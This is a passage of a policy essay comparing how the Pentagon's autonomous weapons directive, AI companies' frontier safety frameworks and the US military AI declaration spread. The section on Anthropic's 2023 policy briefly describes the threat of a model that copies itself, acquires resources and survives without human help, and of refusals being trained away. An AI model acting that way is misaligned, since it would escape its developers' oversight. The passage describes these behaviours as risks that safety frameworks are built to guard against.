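| **Who must approve** | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
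| **Testing** | Plans for realistic tests | Results of those tests |
| **Human judgment** | A design that allows it | A demonstration with the actual controls, training and tactics |
| **Legal review** | Preliminary | Complete |

Before development, the three officials must also verify that the munition's design and intended use account for risks to anything that is not a target. They would presumably want to know, for example, how it distinguishes an army truck from a civilian one. Before fielding, they must verify that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly if it goes wrong, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings or use that might cause failures. If the officials refuse at either stage, the flowchart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

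A small change in the design can alter the result. If the Army let an operator stop the munition and assigned the munition to protect a convoy of robot trucks, the answer to the question about uncrewed vehicles would be yes, and the munition would not need senior review. If the Army later wanted an approved version to attack people as well as vehicles, the new targets would probably be different enough to require both approvals again.

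Anyone can work through this example using only the published text, but outsiders cannot find out whether the Pentagon has ever put such a munition through the review or what the reviewers decided.

### A deliberate publication

The 2012 text was already "cleared for public release" and available on a Pentagon website. The US Department of Defense announced the reissue in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, which included a link to the full text. The release tied the update to the department's commitment to being "a transparent global leader in establishing responsible policies" on military autonomy and AI.

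Horowitz gave reporters a more mundane explanation at the time. The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, so the release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", as Breaking Defense reported. That deadline explains why the new version appeared in January 2023, but not why the Pentagon made it public and advertised it as leadership. By 2025 Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was calling the directive "a role model" for countries making their own policies.

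There is less evidence that the directive was meant to set an international norm when it was issued in 2012, since most of the statements about leadership come from a decade later. International talks on these weapons had not begun, and the text, which assigns duties to dozens of Pentagon offices, seems to have been written for colleagues.

### What the Pentagon kept back

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". This aggregate result covered more than six years, but it is hard to interpret. According to Breaking Defense, it could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review or that officials had waived the review for any that did. Kahn supports the first reading in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*, written shortly before the 2023 update,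 stating that nobody had developed or proposed to the department a system that fell under the directive. A weapon may also have escaped review by accident, since the buying process contained no step for checking.

In 2023 officials stopped saying whether any weapon had gone through the review. When campaigners asked at a briefing that January, an unnamed official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes several more attempts to find out that year. Horowitz and a spokesperson both said that they could not comment on particular systems. A senior expert said in August that the department had started the process but that details were "not unclassified". DefenseScoop asked whether silence was now official policy and did not get an explicit reason for it.

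The good reasons for keeping individual cases secret apply less well to a count of them. In 2019 the Pentagon gave a count of zero without apparent harm. But if an organisation announces a zero and later refuses to repeat it, people may suspect that the number has risen. It could avoid this by never giving a number, or by promising one every year after a delay long enough to protect current projects. It should choose before anyone asks, because it cannot take back its first answer.

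The silence also prevents outsiders from judging how demanding the review is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes it as "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz describes "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". The published criteria fit both descriptions, since three officials could spend either an afternoon or months applying them. Knowing how many proposals the officials rejected or sent back would help show which description is more accurate.

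### Human Rights Watch's objections and the replies

Human Rights Watch accepts that the 2012 directive was "an important, if imperfect, step" and welcomes some later additions, such as the limit on the area of an attack. It mainly objects that the directive prohibits nothing. Officials can approve any autonomous weapon, including one that targets people, and can waive the review if the need is urgent. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control", and regulation of other autonomous weapons.

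Officials do not dispute that the directive contains no prohibitions. Horowitz defends this by arguing that the criteria restate what any weapon should satisfy. An autonomous weapon that troops could not use lawfully would fail its legal review, so a separate ban would be unnecessary. This answers the concern about unlawful weapons, but some people think a machine should not select human targets even when the law of war would permit the attack, and no review procedure could settle that disagreement.

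Several objections concern wording. Human Rights Watch noticed that "shall" had become "will", which might suggest a weaker duty. The Pentagon official at the January briefing attributed the change to the department's style guide. The guide does tell writers not to use "shall", and the 2012 text had already used "will" for some of its most important testing duties, so the explanation is convincing. There was no comparable explanation for replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence", which Scharre also considers softer.

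Human Rights Watch also worried about the new definition of an "unintended engagement". The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to things that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the directive might no longer cover an attack that hit its intended target but also destroyed civilian infrastructure. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new wording gives this reply some support, since it expressly includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage".

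Human Rights Watch also objected to the removal of the word "control" from several passages, and noted that American diplomats had repeatedly opposed the word in international meetings. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to keep only judgment. The passages about enemies taking over a weapon lost little of substance, because the new text still requires protection against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". But other countries can use a government's published policy in negotiations with it, and their delegations could have quoted the old wording against American diplomats.

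Critics and supporters agree that the new text makes autonomous weapons easier to develop. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it gives "a green light" to commanders and project managers, who now know how to get approval. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots when it began, called it "not a policy of self-restraint". Horowitz complains that the directive's reputation as a ban has held back useful weapons. So a country that copied the review might field autonomous weapons sooner than one with no policy, although it would presumably test them better.

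### The directive's wording in other texts

One can look for the directive's influence on other governments by comparing its definition of autonomous weapons, its phrase about human judgment and its review procedure with theirs. Of the three, the definition has spread the furthest. According to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, participants in the international debate widely used the 2012 version, and non-governmental organisations adopted its concept.

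The same article describes an unusually clear case of shared wording. On 25 January 2023 the Pentagon changed "a human operator" in the definition to "an operator". On 13 March the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles containing the new definition to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Nobody would have made the same edit independently within seven weeks. But the United States was one of the six sponsors, so the draft shows only that its five partners accepted American wording, much as other governments voted for the American text on satellites.

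Even this small edit can be read in different ways. The article argues that dropping "human" might one day let a machine count as the operator. Scharre had already dismissed this reading because the glossary defines an operator as "a person". The article replies that a company can also be a person in law. This reply seems strained, since the directive still requires human judgment over the use of force. But a government that adopts the definition without the glossary would leave open whether a machine could be an operator.

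The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been less widely adopted. American diplomats have made it central to their position at the UN for years, and the United States later put it in the declaration. But Human Rights Watch reports that "human control" and "meaningful human control" are more common internationally. The Pentagon opposes "meaningful human control" because, as Horowitz explains, it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. Israel and Russia also reject the term, while Britain, France, China and South Korea have called for some form of it.

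Britain is a useful test because it is a close US ally and publishes its own policy. It did not adopt the American definition at first. According to Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, the British government has defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". That seems to cover only highly sophisticated future systems, whereas the broader definitions used elsewhere cover some existing weapons. Britain could therefore say it had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons, even if it owned weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

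Later British texts are closer to the American one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". The words "appropriate" and "select" also appear in the directive, but they are ordinary words that British drafters could have chosen independently. The ministry's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) then bases British policy on "meaningful human control", a phrase the Pentagon rejects, and says this control is exercised through context-appropriate involvement.

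There is little sign that Britain borrowed the US directive's review procedure. The directive starts with whether a weapon selects its own targets and sends certain weapons to named officials for review. JSP 936 covers all of the ministry's AI and sets out principles, ethics governance and requirements for each system's whole life, according to the summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. Both policies tend to avoid listing forbidden weapons, but any military that wanted to keep its options open would prefer to do the same.

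The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) presents JSP 936 as a more detailed successor to five ethical principles the ministry published in 2022. Those principles, which include responsibility, reliability and reducing bias, overlap with the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. If Britain took anything from American policy, the Pentagon's principles are a more likely source than the directive.

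In Japan's case, the clearest evidence is the March 2023 draft. By sponsoring it, Japan accepted the American definition in a diplomatic text. Its sponsorship does not show whether Japanese officials review weapons as the Pentagon does, or whether Japan would have proposed the same definition without American involvement.

### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Informal discussions on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States has opposed negotiating new law and argued for voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support, according to Human Rights Watch.

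The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement, about half the membership of the United Nations (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

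Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account that is sympathetic to the treaty's supporters. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around all the operative parts of the proposal. On the last night, its supporters gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both terms. The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

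JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The outcome suits the United States, because no new treaty constrains national policies such as the directive for now, but it is poor evidence that the directive persuaded anyone. The directive had been public for 14 years, and about half the world's states still wanted binding rules. The consensus rule and Russian objections blocked those rules, and the objections had no visible connection to the Pentagon's review.

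The directive has therefore spread language much more than procedure. Its definition is short and makes sense outside the directive, so diplomats can use it whatever they think of American policy. The word "appropriate" is even easier to accept, because each government can decide what it means. Britain and the United States could both promise appropriate human involvement and still disagree about whether a missile that nobody can recall meets that promise. The senior review depends on particular Pentagon offices, and because the Pentagon does not release the results, a foreign ministry cannot tell whether an equivalent would be worth building. The Pentagon could claim that the review had spread only if another country required named officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive it.

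## Writing a policy that others can copy: the AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' frontier safety frameworks have spread further than the Pentagon's senior review. By December 2025, eleven companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a framework. They could use the same structure without having Anthropic's staff or models, or agreeing with it about which dangers matter most.

### A conditional promise

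The structure has five steps. The company names a danger, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It tests its models for that ability and lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold must have. Finally, it states what it will do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, which usually means delaying the release or pausing training.

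This design comes largely from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability means that outsiders can check whether the company keeps its promises, and the company does not change them hastily or in secret.

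METR argued that a conditional promise would appeal to people who disagree about AI. Someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who thinks the worry is premature can both accept a rule that halts development only when tests find dangerous abilities, though METR acknowledged that both must trust the tests. METR also supplied sample wording for each component, and its page *Published company policies* now offers complete example frameworks, including one for companies whose models are not at the frontier.

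### One threshold from 2023

Anthropic (2023) built its first RSP around "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model could reach level 3 in two ways, one of which was showing an early ability to replicate itself.

The danger was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set the threshold at a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks that such a model would have to perform. The threshold also covered abilities that further training could bring out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. A model that refused to do these tasks could therefore still be at level 3, because someone who stole it could cheaply train it to stop refusing.

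Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. Since a model can improve between tests, Anthropic aimed for tests that would give early warning, with a sixfold safety margin.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, the tests should give a warning from 10 units upwards. At worst, Anthropic would test the model just below 10 units, find nothing, and get the warning at the next test, just below 40, when the model was still well short of 60. With only a threefold margin, the warnings would start at 20 units, and the second test could come as late as 80, when the model was already dangerous. The calculation assumes that testers can get a model to show everything it can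 do. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the upper limit of a model's abilities.

Anthropic was more worried about someone stealing a level 3 model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, than about the model escaping by itself, which the company did not expect. Most of the safeguards it required before training therefore concerned theft. They had to make criminals and terrorists unlikely to succeed, and make theft significantly expensive for governments. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, experts would try to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic would monitor its use automatically and keep records for at least 30 days.

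If a test gave a warning before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, it would write a better one and amend the policy before continuing. If the warning was right, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place and Anthropic had defined the next level. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

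Another company could change the 50 percent, the fourfold interval or the list of tasks and keep everything else.

### From one policy to twelve

The idea came from METR, although Anthropic published its policy first. METR was already advising several organisations when Anthropic's RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, and it published its own proposal a week later. When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it credited METR's framework with inspiring its approach.

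That same month the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The request covered nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first was "responsible capability scaling", which adds the word "capability" to METR's phrase. The government published replies from seven companies on 27 October. In its reply, OpenAI said it was developing a Preparedness Framework, according to the summary of OpenAI (2023). OpenAI released the beta version on 18 December.

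Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework shortly before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the largest American developers along with companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Judging by the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the commitments follow the same steps as METR's proposal. Signatories assess a model's risks, set thresholds, explain their safeguards and describe what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

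Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine were American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Magic, a small company that builds coding models. The other three were Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

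METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that had not published a safety framework, including Mistral of France and Inflection AI of the United States. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for on-device AI.

The newer evidence covers fewer companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found no published framework at three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. More companies elsewhere may have published frameworks, since California and the European Union now have rules that call for them.

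### Chinese companies and institutes

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu (now Z.ai) at the summit, and 01.AI and Minimax afterwards. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. By late 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, while twelve of the seventeen signatories from other countries had.

In July 2025, however, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "red lines" that a model should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, much like the thresholds and safety margin in Anthropic's first policy. The framework has a similar structure to the companies' frameworks but lacks the company promises that normally go with it, because a research institute cannot commit commercial developers to anything.

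The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to the country's regulation and criticises them for leaving safety strategy to the government. One reason they have not published frameworks may be that a voluntary framework gains a company little if its most important audience is a regulator that issues its own instructions. But Mistral, based in a region with strict AI law, has not published a full framework either, and nor has Inflection, so China's circumstances cannot be the whole explanation.

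### What the companies copied

METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements:

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
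| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updates | 12 | None |

Six policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The policies also cover similar dangers. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons or something close to them, and eleven cover cyberattacks, if one counts Cohere's concern with malware. Six cover AI that automates AI research. Few address manipulation or a model that works against its developer.

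The companies mostly copied the template's structure but not its wording. OpenAI's framework uses its own vocabulary of scorecards and risk levels, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes its structure as similar to that of METR's outline. OpenAI's framework also tracked AI that is unusually good at persuading people, a danger that Anthropic's first policy did not mention.

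A few details match more closely. Magic's policy lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a danger, which is METR's name for a model's ability to copy itself and survive in the wild. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework kept the three-month interval but raised the compute threshold to sixfold. Naver's policy also calls for tests every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Naver probably took that number from Google DeepMind, since nothing about the technology makes six the obvious choice.

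### What they did not copy

The companies put their thresholds in different places, even for the same danger. METR quotes what each company wrote about biological or chemical weapons:

| Company | When stronger safeguards apply or release must wait | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | Not given in the threshold |
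| OpenAI | It gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | It helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | It meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or someone with a science education with a known one | Not given in the threshold |
| Meta | It significantly helps with an attack that could be catastrophic | Not given in the threshold |
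| xAI | It answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry | Nothing |

xAI's number is the most precise, but it measures something different. Anthropic tests versions of its models without their safety training, to find out what they are able to do. xAI counts how often the model answers. A highly capable model that reliably refuses would pass xAI's test and could still cross Anthropic's threshold.

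A threshold can also become ineffective because of what it compares a model against. In 2023 Anthropic measured danger against search engines and textbooks and left out other companies' models, so that one company's recklessness would not excuse another's. Meta's rule for stopping development applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so it may not apply if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards together.

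The companies' commitments to stop differ even more than METR's count shows. The Anthropic policy that METR compared required the company to pause training if a new model became as capable as one for which the necessary security was not ready. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but its chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. METR's list includes NVIDIA because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Amazon promises not to release a dangerous model but does not promise to stop developing it.

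Outside checks hardly spread. METR found something on accountability in all twelve policies because it counted intentions. In a study done at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues looked for specific commitments instead, scoring the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive in charge of risk.

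These are demanding criteria for a young industry, and the scores involve judgment. Comparing companies with each other avoids part of this problem. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Governance is also where companies could most easily borrow from older industries, so a lack of examples cannot explain why they have not.

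### The "race to the top"

Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would follow. In its reply to the British government, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. The 2023 announcement expressed the hope that a common standard might create a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies to solve safety problems. Anthropic (2026) later described this as one of the ways in which the RSP was meant to change the industry. The argument needs four premises:

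1. Other companies notice a published policy and can write a similar one.
2. They want to match or improve on it, because someone whose opinion matters to them will reward it.
3. The policy binds them, so they cannot train or release a more capable model until they have built the safeguards.
4. Competition to build the best model therefore also becomes competition to build safeguards.

The structure has spread, which supports the first premise. The second is uncertain because Anthropic does not specify who gives the reward. The third holds only for policies that require a company to stop, and many policies leave that decision to the company's leaders. Some evidence supports the fourth. To meet its level 3 standard, Anthropic developed software that detects and blocks requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and it reports that some other companies have introduced similar filters.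 In this area, companies appear to have followed one another in building safeguards as well as writing policies.

Anthropic also concludes that the RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI adopted its framework three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind about eight months after. This timing is consistent with Anthropic's claim, but several other causes would have led to much the same timing.

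### Rival explanations

METR may have influenced the other companies directly. It had tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it was consulting several parties before anyone had published a policy. In September 2023, it predicted that more than one developer would adopt a policy within a few months. OpenAI could have written a framework on METR's advice even if Anthropic had kept its own policy private. But OpenAI knew of the precedent, because when OpenAI (2023) released the Preparedness Framework, it acknowledged other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies". Anthropic therefore probably had some influence, though the acknowledgement doesn't show that it was decisive.

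Governments were also asking companies for safety frameworks. OpenAI presented its framework partly as a way to meet the voluntary commitments that it, Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023, two months before the RSP. The British government made its request after those commitments. The Seoul summit seems to have been the biggest influence on the companies that published later. In August 2024 METR knew of three detailed frameworks and a shorter policy from Magic, so at least eight of the twelve appeared after the Seoul commitments, and they came from companies that had signed. OpenAI also timed a progress report on its summit promises for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025)).

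DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with the American companies and could read the same policies, but they did not sign at Seoul, and neither has published a framework. If competition alone had produced the frameworks, at least one of the two would probably have published its own. The comparison with companies that did sign is imperfect, because those that already wanted a framework were more willing to sign. Signing also does not guarantee publication, since Zhipu and Mistral signed but have not published frameworks.

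People and ideas also moved between the organisations. METR credits the researcher Paul Christiano with many of the ideas in its proposal, and Anthropic's first policy also names him. Christiano and Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the government compiled its list of practices with help from companies, academics and civil society. People who had discussed the same dangers for years could be expected to write similar documents.

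Companies may also have expected regulation. METR's 2023 proposal refers to a California state senator and to Donelan, both of whom had already talked about responsible scaling. A company that expects a law has reason to show that it does not need one, or to have its own practice ready for legislators to copy. The Federation of American Scientists, which supports the frameworks overall, worries that they might make government action seem less urgent.

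These explanations overlap, since the Seoul commitments have the structure that METR proposed and Anthropic first put into practice. Most plausibly, METR designed the template, Anthropic showed that a leading company would accept it, and governments then got many more companies to promise the same. Anthropic's example probably had the most effect on OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It may have influenced the later companies mainly by giving governments something concrete to ask for.

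### Which incentive drives the race?

Sceptics doubt the second premise. A customer who wants the most capable model gains little from its developer's promise to pause, and the developer may lose the customer to a rival if it keeps that promise. After Anthropic loosened its commitments in 2026, the blogger Zvi asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

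One reply is that companies also care what recruits and regulators think. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Recruits and regulators can easily see whether a company has a framework, but they will find it much harder to judge whether its threshold for biological weapons is strict. So companies have a stronger incentive to publish a framework than to make it demanding, which fits the pattern of many companies adopting a similar structure but scoring low.

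The incentive to promise a pause also weakens as models improve. Suppose a company expects to gain 2 units of goodwill from the promise and to lose 20 if it has to pause. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance of having to pause, the expected loss is 1 and the promise is worth making. At 50 percent the expected loss is 10, and the company has reason to soften the promise. This would explain why companies copied one another when the thresholds were far away, and why several have weakened their promises as the thresholds came closer. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that have. But Anthropic cannot have assumed its first policy would be easy to keep, because it predicted in 2023 that level 3 might become a difficult constraint within a year or two. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

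METR, by contrast, replied that voluntary promises would not be enough. It saw the policies as practice for later rules that would bind everyone, and it expected outsiders to demand more than companies had asked of themselves. Because cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, METR suggested an exception that would let a company continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. The company would have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. This exception makes the promise easier for a competitive company to accept, but it also means that one reckless company can release all the others from their promises. If METR is right, competition between companies will not be enough without a law, and publishing the policies helps mainly by giving lawmakers a tested model.

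### Lessons for a first publisher

The first company to publish a policy can make it easier to copy by dividing it into parts that work separately. Cohere could adopt safeguards on deployment without deciding when it would stop training a model, and G42 could add tests in Arabic and Hindi without changing anything else. But a company that copies the policy can also leave out the expensive parts and still appear to have a complete framework. The first company can reduce this risk by writing each threshold, its safeguards and the duty to stop as a single clause. Anyone comparing the two policies could then see if the second company had kept the threshold and deleted the rest.

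Neutral names also help, because a company can more easily adopt a practice that does not carry a competitor's brand. The Federation of American Scientists objected that "responsible scaling" implies that companies should keep building more capable models, and preferred OpenAI's term "preparedness". Most later companies chose their own names, which did not harm the structure of the policies.

Definitions need to make sense to readers who don't know the publisher. Anthropic's first policy had a clear test for self-replication, with listed tasks and a success rate. For weapons, it asked whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that reasonable people could disagree about what that meant. Vague wording is easier to adopt because it commits the follower to less. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021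 is a better example because the standard stays the same when other companies release dangerous systems.

Companies with different products will want their own thresholds. Cohere's framework, for example, concentrates on malware, discrimination and insecure code, so it has little in common with Anthropic's except the type of document. A publisher can leave the thresholds open and still specify that every company that copies its framework must state the danger, the test, the basis of comparison, who makes the decision and who can overrule it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made "exportable" one of its three aims for managing risk, but another company can copy the policy's headings without adopting the commitments under them.

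A company would benefit from giving its draft to an outsider before publishing, along with an invented test result just above a threshold. If that person cannot tell whether the company would have to stop, others will be able to copy the text without having to stop either.

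## Gathering endorsements: the US declaration on military AI

The AI companies each wrote their own policy on a shared pattern, whereas the United States wrote a single declaration on military AI and asked other governments to endorse it. Governments without offices like the Pentagon's can endorse the declaration because it describes practices in general terms. It also covers much more than the directive. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" includes payroll and recruiting software as well as weapons. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration.

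### From no endorsers to 58

The United States launched the declaration without co-signatories on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Months later it still had not announced any, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. On 1 November, Vice-President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The State Department named 46 on 13 November, including the United States, and the Pentagon's news service soon reported 47. The count reached 54 in March 2024 and 58 at the end of that year, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

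The 58 endorsing states equal about 30 percent of the UN's membership, just below the one-third that has tended to be the tipping point for norms. But adoption slowed when it should have been speeding up if a cascade were near. The declaration gained seven endorsers in the four months after November 2023 and only four in the next nine months.

The State Department's November release, also titled *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, shows which military powers were on board at the start:

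| On the list of November 2023 | Not on it |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Türkiye, Japan, South Korea, Australia | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, North Korea, Ukraine |

Ukraine, Bahrain and New Zealand had joined by March 2024. Breaking Defense reported that China, Russia, India, Iran and North Korea were still absent. A State Department official told the outlet that the endorsers were "not a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list". That was only partly true, since 29 of the 46 states named in November belonged to NATO, which then had 31 members, and several others were American allies in Asia and the Pacific. The November list also included Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco, but no Latin American or South Asian country.

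The number of endorsements is a poor measure of how much military AI the declaration covers, because San Marino counts as much as Türkiye, which exports armed drones. Ukraine's endorsement matters more than most because Ukraine has experimented with AI-guided attack drones in a war. But Russia, its enemy in that war, has not endorsed the declaration, and neither has China, the rival that American planners worry about most. Both are critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and the declaration has made no progress with either.

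### The directive and the declaration compared

The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures. Five of them have close relatives in the directive:

| Subject | The directive (2023) | The declaration (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Required for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the military buys or modifies | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" |
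| Senior oversight | Three officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding | Senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" high-consequence uses |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an adversary who adapts | "Appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" over a system's whole life |
| Training | Before fielding, officials check that training and tactics allow human judgment | People who use or approve a system understand its limits and avoid automation bias |
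| Switching off | A weapon that cannot finish within the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator | Safeguards against failure, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" |

The declaration covers the same subjects but omits most of the duties. Legal review becomes one example of an appropriate step, and Steene and Jenks mention two others: training in the law of war and a system for reporting violations. An endorser could therefore arguably satisfy the measure without reviewing any weapon.

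Steene and Jenks cite the directive's review as an example of the senior oversight the measure calls for. They add that senior officials must oversee military AI in particular, not just supervise the defence ministry in general. But the measure does not define "high-consequence", specify how senior the officials must be or give them the power to refuse. Briefing a minister on each large AI project might therefore count as oversight.

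Training is an exception, since the declaration is more specific than the directive about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. This danger is at least as great with software that recommends targets as with weapons that select their own, and the directive covers that software only if it is part of a weapon.

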